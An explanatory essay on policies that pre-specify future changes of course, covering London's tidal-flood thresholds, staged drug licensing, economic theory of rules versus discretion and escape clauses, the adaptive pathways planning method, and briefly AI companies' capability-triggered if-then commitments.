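# Writing future changes of course into policy: adaptive pathways, staged drug licensing and capability-triggered AI rules

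## What does it mean to write a change of course into a policy in advance?

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, London's plan for tidal flooding, ties new defences to water levels rather than fixed dates. One of these is the water level at Southend-on-Sea that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. Engineers must finish raising the walls downstream of the Thames Barrier before that level passes 5.24 metres above the national datum, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021). The plan also sets dates based on sea-level projections, but when the projections change, officials move the dates and keep the required heights the same, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

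A policy of this kind states in advance what will change and what evidence will trigger the change. Planners, regulators and companies have written such policies for climate adaptation, drug licensing and AI. Climate planners know that the sea is rising but not how fast, so they lay out a pathway, a sequence of measures in which each begins when the one before it is no longer adequate. In drug regulation, adaptive licensing (later called adaptive pathways) is a planned sequence in which a regulator first authorises a drug for a small group of patients, then may widen or withdraw the licence as evidence arrives from studies that continue after the first approval. In AI policy the usual form is the if-then commitment, a promise or rule that if an AI model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, takes as its main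 example a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that users could not get such help from the model and that terrorists could not steal it.

The obvious alternative is to make a plan and keep to it, which works until conditions depart from what the planners assumed. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, complained that most planners still design for a single most likely future, or for a small number of imagined ones, and that a plan tuned to one future can perform much worse after quite small deviations from it. Policymakers can amend the plan when conditions change, but they may not. In 1983 the US Congress repaired the finances of Social Security, the federal pension system, in a deal meant to last at least 75 years. By 2016 the system's trustees expected the money to run out in 2034, and Congress had not responded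 to the worsening projections. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, calls this "policy drift", in which a policy stays the same while the conditions that justified it change.

Policymakers could instead leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, but this invites backsliding. Suppose a government agrees today to pay for higher flood walls once the sea has risen by a certain amount. When it has, the bill is due immediately, while the flood may be decades away. The officials who judge whether the sea has risen enough must also find the money, and every year they will have a respectable case for waiting another year.

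A commitment is a limit that someone places now on what a decision-maker may do later, and it is meant to hold even when it becomes inconvenient. Discretion is the freedom to choose whatever action looks best at the time, with no prior rule. A contingent rule, which economists call state-contingent, is fixed in advance and prescribes different actions in different circumstances. It is attractive because it might give some of the firmness of a commitment while still letting the action vary. However, a contingent rule doesn't bind anyone if its author is free to drop it.

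The last term, deep uncertainty, describes situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Walker's definition is slightly wider and includes disagreement about which model describes the system and how to value the results. He grades uncertainty by level. At shallower levels, planners can attach probabilities to a forecast. At a deeper level, they can list several plausible futures but cannot say how likely each is. He uses "deep" for the deepest level, at which they know only that they do not know.

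Grading uncertainty matters because a contingent rule needs a list of circumstances. For a rising sea the list is short, since nearly everything of interest depends on the sea level, and nobody knows when it will reach a given height. Walker recommends adaptive plans even for the deepest level of uncertainty. Nobody can set a trigger for an event that nobody has thought of, so he adds a provision to reassess the whole plan when its assumptions fail. He also lists other ways to cope, including building for the worst case (likely to be very expensive), making sure that the system recovers quickly from whatever happens, and choosing a fixed plan that does tolerably well across many futures. A fixed plan can therefore take uncertainty into account, and writing a change of course in advance needs to offer enough benefit to justify the added complexity.

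### The six parts

That machinery has six parts, and an invented example shows them all. A town's reservoir holds 10,000 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres). In a dry summer the town draws 60 megalitres a day, and a hosepipe ban cuts that to 50. Once the reservoir is less than 15% full, the pumps suck in silt and the supply fails. The council can lay an emergency pipe to a nearby river, but the work takes 30 days. It adopts a two-stage rule.

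| Part | What it is | In the reservoir rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | A quantity or event that someone monitors to see whether the plan still works | How full the reservoir is, read every Monday |
| Trigger | The value of the signpost at which a pre-specified action is due | 60% full for the first stage, 35% for the second |
| Prescribed action | What must then happen | A hosepipe ban at 60%; work on the emergency pipe at 35% |
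| Lead time | The time from deciding on an action to the action being effective | A day for the ban, 30 days for the pipe |
| Declaring body | The person or body that declares the trigger met | The county's water engineer |
| Amendment procedure | How, when and by whose vote the rule may change | A council vote in November, never between May and September |

The council gets the 35% figure by working backwards from 15%, the level before which the pipe has to carry water. With the ban in force and no rain, the reservoir loses 50 megalitres a day, or half a percentage point, so it drops by 15 points while the contractors work. They must therefore start by 30%. The engineer reads the gauge only once a week, so the level may be below the line for almost seven days before anyone knows, and it could fall by up to 3.5 more points in that time. This brings the total to 33.5%, which the council rounds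 up to 35%. The calculation assumes that people obey the ban. If they ignore it, the reservoir falls by 0.6 points a day, and in the worst case the pipe starts carrying water about four days after the taps have run dry.

The trigger therefore has to come well before the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a current measure no longer meets its objective. *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2021), a guide for New Zealand's local councils, calls this point the adaptation threshold and describes it as "what people do not want to happen". Other writers use "threshold" for the trigger, which causes some confusion. London's 5.24 metres is a level by which the walls must already be standing, so starting to build them at that level would be years too late.

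Lead times are also longer than construction alone. Lawrence and colleagues include the time needed to consult residents, settle who pays, change land-use plans, get consents and buy land. They estimate that a groyne may need only a short lead time, but that moving a community back from the coast in stages will probably take a few decades. They also advise councils to watch for an earlier warning, which they call a signal, so that people start talking before the trigger is reached and they have to act.

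The declaring body matters because few real signposts are as clear as a number on a gauge. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a single great flood, even the largest on record, does not show that the climate has altered a river's behaviour. Only a run of floods over many years can show that, and somebody has to judge when the run is long enough. The physical trigger they tested was more likely to be right than wrong, but they did not think it reliable enough to justify an investment decision on its own. They want councils to combine several indicators and to settle beforehand who decides that the agreed level has been reached. The choice also matters politically. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argued that governments often politicise a statistic when they attach automatic consequences to it. This is why, in the invented town, the county's engineer reads the gauge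 rather than the mayor, who faces an election in September.

The November vote on amendments is a compromise. If the council could repeal its rule by a show of hands on the evening the gauge reads 35%, the rule would hardly bind it, but if it could never amend the rule, it could end up laying a pipe to a river that has dried up. The councillors can therefore correct the numbers, but only when the reservoir is filling and residents aren't upset about their lawns. London follows a similar procedure on a slower schedule, with officials checking the state of the estuary every five years and updating the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out.

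### Three strengths of trigger

Three towns could use the same gauges and percentages and still have very different policies, depending on what happens when the water level drops below the threshold. The first has an automatic trigger, so a hosepipe ban takes effect that night without a vote. The second has a duty to decide, so the council must meet within a week and vote for or against a ban. The third has a prompt to review, so the engineer sends the council a report.

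Automatic triggers are common in public finance. Since 1970, unemployed Americans have been able to draw benefits for longer when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Kamin explains that Congress created this programme to replace the temporary extensions it used to pass in each recession, which brought delays and disputes every time. *Dynamic Legislation*, a US law review article, uses its title as the name for statutes that update themselves in this way. One of its examples comes from a recent tax bill, for which lawmakers proposed tax cuts that would shrink automatically if the economy did not grow enough.

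Such a trigger acts quickly and predictably, and its predictability lets businesses and households work out beforehand what the government will do. But the drafters must find a good measure and the right response to it years ahead, and the rule will then depend on that measure alone. Kamin's example is a cap on carbon emissions. A formula can release more permits when their price runs too high, but no formula can adjust for a new study of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Responding to that kind of news takes judgement, so Kamin would have Congress use an alarm or delegate the matter to an agency.

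A duty to decide leaves the decision to policymakers' judgement but tries to stop them from neglecting it. Under a 2003 law, the president must send Congress a proposal when the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, find in two successive annual reports that general taxation will soon provide at least 45% of its funding. Kamin classes this as a "soft alarm", because nothing unpleasant happens if Congress ignores the proposal. With a "loud alarm", lawmakers arrange for something unpleasant to happen if they don't act. The most common kind is an expiry date, which forces them to renew a programme or lose it.

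A prompt to review is the weakest kind of advance commitment. London's plan relies on it more than the talk of thresholds suggests. If projections worsen a great deal, officials consider at the periodic reviews whether to switch to a different pathway; no water level triggers the switch automatically. The thresholds fix when a successor to the present Thames Barrier must be in place, but people will decide what it is. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, with a choice due by 2040 based on cost, environmental impact and engineering. Planners can also combine weaker and stronger commitments in one plan, as in the New Zealand guidance, where an early signal sets off a review and a later trigger sets off the work.

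### Legal duties and published intentions

The strength of a trigger depends on its wording, not on whether anyone can enforce it, so a published intention may well be worded more strictly than a legal duty. A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce, or at least one that the person bound by it cannot cancel alone. A published intention states what an organisation plans to do, and the organisation can revise or abandon it with some embarrassment. The invented council would take on a duty if it passed its reservoir rule as a by-law, but would only announce an intention if it printed the same words in a leaflet.

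Much of what people call pre-commitment is a published promise that its maker can still change. The if-then commitments described in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer came from AI companies' own policies, with little outside oversight. Some were close to automatic on paper: if a model has a certain capability, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. But the same company wrote the rule, tested the model, declared the result and could amend the text. The primer supports such commitments but concedes that voluntary promises shouldn't be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. It even suggests that early versions include an escape clause, which would let a company suspend the rule if a rival that does not follow such rules is close to building more capable models. It defends voluntary promises mostly as practice, because companies can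 find out which tests and safeguards are workable, and governments can later turn those into regulation.

Writing a trigger into law does not guarantee that it will work. The Medicare duty was law, yet President Obama declined to send the required proposals, arguing among other things that Congress could not constitutionally oblige him to recommend legislation. A legislature can also turn off a trigger by the same procedure it used to create it. Kamin therefore doubts that triggers can restrain a majority determined to escape them. He thinks they have a more modest effect, because passing a law in the United States takes the agreement of several parties, any of whom can block it. When they cannot agree, whatever the trigger has set in motion continues. On this view, an automatic trigger in law shifts the burden of assembling a coalition from those who want to act to those who want to stop.

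## When does a conditional rule do better than a fixed rule or a free hand?

Even a far-sighted and honest majority can want to escape its own trigger. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, levees will be the government's best remaining choice. So they build on the plain, and army engineers then build the levees. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to argue that a government can do worse by choosing the best action at every step than by following a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today is not the one the government will want to follow tomorrow, even if its aims stay the same.

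This problem arises because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. It occurs even in a society of identical households, where bad government is more surprising than under a greedy despot, as Stokey (2003) observes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what society wants, and that the government knows how large the effects of its actions will be and when they will come. Their government also takes the future into account, unlike the officials who put off paying for flood walls.

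Kydland and Prescott set this out with two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and a function S gives the value of the whole to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period. By the time that period arrives, x₁ is history, and a government looking for the best π₂ takes it as given. It therefore ignores a term that the best plan would include:

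(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first bracket is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. On the flood plain, it is how many fewer houses people would build if they expected no levees. The second bracket is the value to society of that change in behaviour. Choosing policy step by step gives the best result only if one of the two is zero.

Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected that would spend less on inventing. In the paper's best-known case, a central bank tries to lower unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. People come to expect the higher inflation, so inflation rises and unemployment doesn't fall. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, puts this kind of central bank into a modern model of the economy and finds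 a large welfare loss compared with a bank that keeps to an inflation target.

The argument against a free hand is weaker when nobody acts in anticipation of the policy. Kydland and Prescott contrast economic planning with a game against nature, in which choosing the best action at each step works well. In London, expectations about what the Environment Agency will do don't affect how fast the sea rises, though they do affect property developers' decisions.

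### The full contingent rule

In a footnote, Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty by letting each decision depend on whatever people can observe. A government that could list every possible state of the world, commit to an action for each and observe which state had occurred would have a full contingent rule. Such a rule would never do worse than a fixed rule, because the government could choose the same action for every state. It would never do worse than a free hand either, because the government could commit to the actions it would have taken anyway.

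How much better a conditional rule does depends on the circumstances. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) has a model that makes the comparison easy. Workers in a small country agree their wages, a shock then hits employment, and a policymaker who has seen the shock sets the exchange rate. If he lets the currency fall, prices rise, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. He dislikes inflation but wants more employment than the economy normally provides. The size of that gap, k, measures his temptation to let the currency fall.

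With a free hand, he offsets part of each shock, which is useful, and also tries to close the gap, which is not. Workers expect the second effort and ask for higher wages, so it produces nothing except inflation. With an exchange rate that he can never change, the country has no inflation but no help in a bad year. The best binding rule has him offset a set share of each shock, λ, and leave the gap alone. If σ² is the variance of the shocks and α reflects how strongly employment responds to wages, the rule's advantage works out as follows:

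- over a fixed exchange rate, αλσ²
- over a free hand, αλk²/(1 − λ)

The contingent rule therefore improves most on a fixed rule when shocks are large, and most on a free hand when the temptation is large. If a contingent rule isn't feasible, then by the same algebra a fixed rate does better than a free hand when σ² is smaller than k²/(1 − λ).

Kydland and Prescott found something similar when they simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. In one run, the first two adjustments helped, but performance then deteriorated until it was decidedly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings in the economy grew with every round. Whenever the process settled down, they could find a simple rule for setting the credit according to the state of the economy that did better, usually by a good margin. But the best rule depended on where the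 economy started, so a government that recalculated later would be tempted to switch to a different one.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company pumps water through hot rock under a town and sells the heat. A fault runs beneath the well, and each winter there is a one-in-five chance that it is under enough strain for the pumping to set off an earthquake. Pumping is worth £10 million to the company and residents combined if the fault is quiet, and −£60 million if it is under that much strain. Pausing for the winter is worth nothing either way.

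| Policy | Working | Value per winter |
|---|---|---|
| Always pump | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | −4 |
| Always pause | 0 | 0 |
| Pause only under strain, with perfect instruments | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| The same rule, with 10% false alarms and 20% missed alarms | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 60 | 4.8 |
| The same rule, with 10% false alarms and 60% missed alarms | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 60 | 0 |

Here, a false alarm means the instruments show strain in a quiet winter, and a missed alarm means they show none in a winter of strain. The rule is worth having even if the instruments are fairly poor. But if they miss 60% of the dangerous winters, the rule is no better than keeping the pumps off.

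A rule can also do worse than the opposite fixed policy of always pumping. If the chance of strain were one in a hundred rather than one in five, always pumping would be worth 9.3, while a rule with 10% false alarms and 20% missed strains would be worth only about 8.8. The company would sit idle in a tenth of safe winters to avoid a rare disaster that it would sometimes fail to prevent. With these error rates, the rule beats constant pumping only when the chance of strain is above about 2%.

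A free hand would do just as well as the rule if the company bore all the losses, because it would read the same instruments and pause in the same winters. But suppose residents pay for the earthquake damage. If the company pumps in a winter of strain, it makes 5 and the residents lose 65. Left to itself, it will pump every winter, and the town is back at −4.

Writing the rule down does not change this by itself. The company will weigh its gain of 5 against what it would lose by breaking the rule, whether through fines, lost permits or angry neighbours. If it would lose 3, it will pump and still be 2 better off. Even with perfect instruments, it will follow the rule only if the loss would be more than 5.

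The penalty also has to hurt the policymaker without hurting everybody else. Obstfeld shows that a penalty falling on society as a whole will not induce him to follow the best rule, because he already weighs society's losses and still doesn't follow it. Obstfeld's example of a penalty that would work is a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. In the town, a fine paid to the residents would work the same way.

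### Rules that can be broken at a price

Kydland and Prescott went some way towards making rules unbreakable, which might seem the surest way to make them hold. They wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They also suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years, which would make discretion all but impossible. But they wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations", which leaves open what should happen in an emergency.

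Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, took up that question for a central bank that lacks a well-defined model of the economy and does not know the probabilities of the shocks that might hit it. Some shocks are so rare that the bank cannot wait until the right response has been learned and built into a formula. If time inconsistency is also a serious problem, Flood and Isard find it attractive to combine a simple, verifiable rule with some discretion. Their assumptions are closer to deep uncertainty than those of the other models here, and their remedy is correspondingly less specific.

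A mixed strategy needs some way to reserve discretion for real emergencies, or the bank will declare emergencies routinely. Lohmann (1990), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, published a correction to Flood and Isard's article, and two years later she proposed a model with such a safeguard. A policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker then does too little to help in a slump. The policymaker therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty for using it. Dismissal is not worth the penalty in an ordinary slump, so the banker can ignore complaints, but it would be in an extreme one, so the banker gives way. The size of the penalty thus determines how severe a slump must be before the banker changes policy.

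A breach cost of 7 would do this in the heated town. In a dangerous winter with no emergency, the company would gain only 5 by pumping, so it would leave the pumps off. If the gas supply failed and the town offered the company 20 to heat the houses despite the risk from the fault, the company would pay the 7 and pump. With a breach cost of 4, it would pump in every dangerous winter. With a cost of 25, it would not pump even when the gas failed, and the town would freeze. The rule doesn't have to list a gas failure in advance, but whoever sets the breach cost has to guess how much pumping would be worth in a real emergency.

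That guess is hard to make in practice. A penalty that varied with circumstances might do better than a flat one, but Obstfeld points out that designing it would take very detailed knowledge of the economy, which nobody has. The penalties that real policymakers face are much cruder.

### A limit with free choice inside it

Sometimes only the decision-maker knows which state has arrived. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person dividing money between spending and saving. The person expects to learn more about their needs, which is a reason to keep options open, but also expects to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to rule some out. They must choose beforehand which affordable options to leave available.

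If outsiders can observe the need, the person can sign a contract that allows extra withdrawals only for a broken boiler. If they cannot, a tempted person will report a broken boiler even when the boiler works. A contingent rule is useless in that case, because the person it is supposed to restrain also decides when its condition holds.

Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Beyond a certain level of spending, the person would not have approved more in advance even for their most urgent need, so ruling it out does no harm and prevents some overspending. Under certain conditions, the minimum is the only rule the person needs, and they can save as much above it as they like. Amador and colleagues suggest that the same analysis may help to explain regulations such as minimum schooling laws, which require a certain amount of schooling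 and let families decide whether to go further.

Halac and Yared apply the approach to a government that is too inclined to spend now and privately observes the shocks to its finances, which persist from year to year. They note that a fiscal constitution can't spell out a response to every shock, so it may be best to leave the government some discretion. A deficit ceiling is a familiar way to do this. Below the ceiling, ministers can respond to a recession or a flood without having to prove anything. The drawback is that the same ceiling applies during a true catastrophe and an expensive election campaign.

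Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the original results on this point. It shows that the best arrangement can include a penalty that costs the person money and benefits nobody, and that this penalty can fall on the person whose need is greatest. In effect, someone in real trouble might pay to go past the limit, which is similar to Lohmann's costly override.

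The choice between a conditional rule and a limit therefore depends largely on whether an outsider can verify the trigger. A rule tied to a reservoir's level can work because a county engineer can read the gauge. If the trigger were the town's need for water, and only the mayor knew what that was, a cap on withdrawals would be safer.

### When the escape clause causes the crisis

Lohmann's override works because policymakers face a penalty for using it, so they use it only in extreme cases. Obstfeld objects that which cases count as extreme can depend on what people expect. He was writing about the European Monetary System, whose members pegged their currencies to one another but could change the pegs if they accepted some political damage. In his model, the policymaker faces a fixed penalty for devaluing and devalues when a shock is bad enough to justify that penalty.

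If workers come to think a devaluation more likely, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves from the price rises it would bring. At the existing exchange rate, higher wages mean fewer jobs, so the policymaker will now accept the penalty for devaluing after a milder shock, as the workers feared. Had they expected him to hold firm, wages would have stayed lower and he would have held firm through the same shock. The same clause with the same penalty can therefore lead to a good outcome or a bad one. In the bad one, unemployment is higher even in years without a devaluation, because employers are paying wages set in expectation of one. A later version of the paper, *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996), adds that a switch from one outcome to the other may look like a sudden speculative attack.

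Obstfeld worked through four numerical cases. He measured the loss under each policy as the percentage increase in the standard deviation of the shocks that would leave a policymaker with the best binding rule equally badly off. A loss of 100% means that the standard deviation would have to double.

| Temptation (k) | Share of shocks offset (λ) | Escape clause, best outcome | Escape clause, other outcomes | Fixed rate | Free hand |
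|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.5 | 26% | none | 41% | 32% |
| 0.0075 | 0.9 | 137% | 150% | 216% | 490% |
| 0.015 | 0.9 | 190% | 265% | 216% | 1,066% |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 87% | 240%, 329% | 100% | 336% |

(The 1,066% follows from his formulas, and the other figures are his, rounded.) In the first case, the escape clause beats both alternatives and there is no bad outcome. The second has a bad outcome, but even that is better than a fixed rate. In the last two, a country that ends up in a bad outcome would have been better off with no clause. In the third case, the chance of a devaluation in any period is about 14% in the good outcome and 45% in the bad one. Obstfeld concludes that if the risk of the bad outcome is substantial, it may be best to set the penalty for devaluing prohibitively high and give up the flexibility.

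These are illustrations, and he offers only a rough check on how realistic they are. He imagines a stern government that would accept three years of unemployment two points above normal to bring inflation down permanently from 1% to zero. If it faces no temptation, its λ is about 0.74, almost the value in the last row. If k is 0.01, the same behaviour implies a λ of about 0.50. So a government can be quite tough on inflation and still be exposed to the problem, but the calculation does not show that any particular country was.

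The heated town could have the same trouble. With a breach cost of 7 and a gain of 5, the company pauses when the fault is under strain. But if homeowners believe it will pump regardless, they scrap their old boilers, and the company must then pay them 4 in compensation if it pauses. Breaking the rule now leaves the company 9 better off than pausing, before the penalty of 7, so it breaks the rule. To prevent this, the town needs a breach cost above 9, but the higher it sets the cost, the fewer emergencies will be serious enough for the company to break the rule.

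An escape clause does not always make things worse. Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, study a central bank that follows a Taylor rule, a formula linking its interest rate to inflation and the state of the economy. Their model has one outcome close to the economy's normal path and several unwanted ones, which adding a particular escape clause eliminates. This does not directly answer Obstfeld, whose model and clause are different. The result is also sensitive to details, as Christiano and Takahashi have to reconcile it with an earlier analysis that reached a sharply different conclusion, and they find that another version of the clause is fragile.

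Obstfeld's analysis suggests a different remedy. The bad outcomes appear when the policymaker decides for himself each time whether to use the clause. If a binding rule set the size of shock at which he could devalue, workers' expectations could not change that threshold, and the clause would itself be a contingent rule with a trigger. But someone would have to enforce the rule, and Obstfeld included a penalty for breach because he doubted that anyone could.

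## How is an adaptive pathway built, step by step?

In most of the economists' models, the government already knows what kinds of shock may come and how it should respond. Flood planners have to find this out, including which measures would cope with a rising sea or a drying river, how long each would last and what could follow it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two older methods into a widely used procedure of the same name. The procedure concentrates on finding good responses and offers much less help with making sure that anyone carries them out.

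### Two parent methods

Adaptive policymaking, which Walker helped to develop, starts with a basic plan and a search for ways it could fail. Planners deal with some of these weaknesses immediately by reducing the harms they think likely, hedging against those that are harder to judge, and trying to influence outside events in the plan's favour. For the rest, they choose signposts and triggers and prepare four kinds of response. The table applies these responses to the invented town with the shrinking reservoir.

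| Response | What it does | In the reservoir town |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Protects the plan without changing it | Inspectors visit streets where people ignore the hosepipe ban |
| Corrective | Adjusts the plan | The council starts work on the emergency pipe at 40% full instead of 35% |
| Capitalising | Uses an opportunity to do better than planned | After a very wet spring, the council drains and repairs an old storage tank |
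| Reassessment | Reopens the whole plan because its main assumptions have failed | The river at the other end of the pipe dries up |

Walker proposes that planners prepare these responses, including the studies, engineering designs and finance, before they adopt the plan, and keep the results until a trigger event occurs. This can also shorten the lead time, because a council with a finished design for its pipe can start digging sooner.

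The other parent method, adaptation pathways, relies more on drawing. Analysts simulate many futures in which the climate and society change year by year, and estimate when each measure would reach its adaptation tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the measure's "sell-by date". Several measures could follow each one, so the possible sequences branch out, and the analysts draw them like a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends where that measure stops working. Planners can change lines at the transfer stations, but they can only move forward because the lines run through time.

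Adaptive policymaking gave planners little guidance on how to find a plan's weaknesses, what order to act in, or whether to hedge against a danger now or just watch it. The pathways map showed the possible sequences of actions but didn't help planners turn them into a plan. The combined method uses the map to choose a sequence, and uses signposts, triggers and prepared responses to keep to it.

### Conditions first, dates second

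When the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to revise the regulations and plans based on the old ones. According to Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, officials wanted a way of planning that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise* describes the current Dutch plan for sea-level rise as one that officials can adjust to scientific, physical or socioeconomic developments.

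The solution was to ask first what conditions would make a measure fail, and then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. Planners had previously asked what the climate would be like in a year such as 2050 and then designed for it.

Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen by one metre. The wall will last 200 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, 100 years at 10 millimetres, and 50 years at 20. As with London's walls, a new projection changes when the sea will reach that limit but not the limit itself, so the engineers can keep most of their work. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it good enough to know that a measure will probably last about 50 years, and no less than 40 or more than 60.

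However, the failure condition depends on what people will tolerate as well as on physics. The 2013 paper tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands in dry periods. The target was a water shortage no more than once in ten years, and existing policy was first estimated to meet it for about 30 years. Newer model results showed that this estimate matched a stricter standard, a shortage once in 100 years. By the ten-year standard, existing policy would last about 50 years. The choice of standard therefore made a difference of about 20 years, with no change in the climate.

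### Seven steps on an invented river

The 2013 paper divided the method into ten steps, which its developers later condensed to seven. They illustrate the steps with the Waas, an invented river with the features of a real branch of the Rhine. Barges on the Waas carry most of the bulk goods between the hinterland and a port on the coast, but in dry spells the river becomes too shallow for them.

The first step is to describe the system, define success and list the main uncertainties. In 25 years of records adapted from real Dutch data, boats could not use the Waas for an average of 29 days a year. The planners want to bring this below 2% of the year, or about 7 days, and they count a policy as failed if it misses the target four years in a row. The main uncertainty is the climate, so they use three scenarios: no climate change, moderate change with slightly wetter summers, and severe change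 with much drier ones. For each scenario, a weather simulator generates ten different series of rainfall and evaporation from 2000 to 2100, which gives 30 possible futures.

In the second step, the planners test existing policy against those futures. It fails in 2003 under all three climate scenarios, which is the earliest possible date because the rule requires four bad years and the simulation starts in 2000. The Waas therefore needs new measures immediately under every scenario.

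The third step is to list possible measures and find out how long each would last. The planners consider two measures that deepen the channel and two that change the fleet.

| Measure | How long it meets the target |
|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | Until 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | Well into the century, but for much less time under severe climate change |
| Small ships | To 2100 in every future |
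| Large-scale dredging | To 2100 in every future |

In the fourth step, they draw the map and compare the routes. The map also includes a combination of small-scale dredging and medium-sized ships, because together they would meet the target until the end of the century, even under severe climate change. The map has nine routes in all, and a scorecard beside it lists the cost and side effects of each.

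The three routes that begin with small-scale dredging do best on the scorecard because they cost relatively little, put off the larger investments and do limited harm. Two other routes each consist of a single measure that works in every future, but both lock the planners in. Switching straight to small ships also has large upfront costs, and dredging on a large scale straight away means paying for a deeper channel before anyone needs it.

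The fifth step turns this into a plan. The planners will dredge on a small scale now and keep three later options open: large-scale dredging, switching to small ships, or combining small-scale dredging with medium-sized ships. To keep these options open, they have to monitor how often the river runs low, protect wildlife from the dredgers and find places to put the spoil. If a later switch to smaller vessels looks likely, they can require shipping companies to replace worn-out vessels with smaller ones. In the sixth step they put the first measures into effect, and in the seventh they monitor the river and switch to another option when it reaches a trigger.

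Medium-sized ships are a poor first measure because another measure would have to be added within about a year, but they are useful later as an addition to dredging. A planner who ranked the four measures by how well each worked alone would probably have dismissed them. The map's main advantage over an ordinary comparison of options is that it shows when a measure that is weak alone can be useful in combination with another.

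The map also shows where monitoring matters. Small-scale dredging is the only one of the four measures whose lifespan depends much on the climate scenario, so planners need the signposts mainly to see when it is nearing its end. The planners drew the map from median dates, so in about half of the simulated futures each tipping point would come on or before the date shown, and planners who switched measures by the calendar could easily be late.

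### A comparison with robust decision making

Robust decision making is another method for planning under deep uncertainty. Analysts simulate a candidate plan in thousands of futures and use a statistical algorithm to find what the futures in which it does badly have in common. They then revise the plan and test it again. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker applied both this method and adaptive pathways to the Waas in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (2016). This time the problem was flooding, and they varied the climate, land use, how easily the dikes failed and how much damage the water did.

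The robust analysis began with 5,000 futures in which nobody did anything new. In 972 of these, floods caused more than €50 billion of damage over the century. The algorithm identified a combination of severe climate change and further urban growth that was present in 91% of those 972 futures. About 90% of all the futures with that combination passed the €50 billion mark. If the population became less dense, there was little reason to act even under severe climate change.

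Several rounds of revision produced a plan with a trigger. The government first raises the dikes to withstand a one-in-500-year flow, with half a metre to spare. If there are strong signs of severe climate change, it moves to a one-in-1,000-year standard. The signpost is the number of days a year on which the river carries less than 1,200 cubic metres of water per second, averaged over 30 years. The plan tracks low flows because great floods are too rare to reveal a trend, and low flows had proved one of the best indicators of climate change on the Rhine.

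For the pathways analysis, a computer searched for good sequences of up to three measures, together with rules for switching between them. A rule brought in the next measure if a flood of a given severity had occurred in the previous five years. The search covered 1,000 candidates and ended with 11, which offered different compromises between cost, damage and casualties, and between good average results and predictable ones. In one, the same one-in-500-year dikes would be enough for 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate. The government could then raise them again or build floating homes.

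The robust analysis ran 70,000 simulations, 5,000 for each of 14 policies, and showed why those policies failed. The pathways analysis ran 200,000, but spread them over 1,000 candidates, so each got only 200. It tested each design less thoroughly but gave a much better idea of the range of designs available.

The two sets of designs shared only one member, raising the dikes to the one-in-1,000-year standard. Kwakkel and colleagues attribute this partly to the triggers. The pathways rules took effect only after a damaging flood, whereas the low-flow signpost could give a warning before one. They suggest including the signpost in a future pathways search. When they scored the robust plan in the same way as the 11 pathways, it was competitive with them, and none beat it on every measure.

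They conclude that the methods complement each other. Planners can use robust decision making to find out which conditions are dangerous and what to monitor, and use pathways to put the measures in order. This seems right, but they compared the plans only on paper, for an invented river, and used one particular version of the pathways method. Planners can also draw a pathways map with local residents and a few expert estimates, without 200,000 simulations.

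### When to use pathways

The method's developers do not recommend it for every problem. Their two most demanding requirements are that planners can put a measure in place quickly compared with the rate at which conditions change, and that they can detect the trend. If a measure takes too long to build, planners have to set the trigger so early that they might as well start now, and if they can't detect the trend, they won't know when to start.

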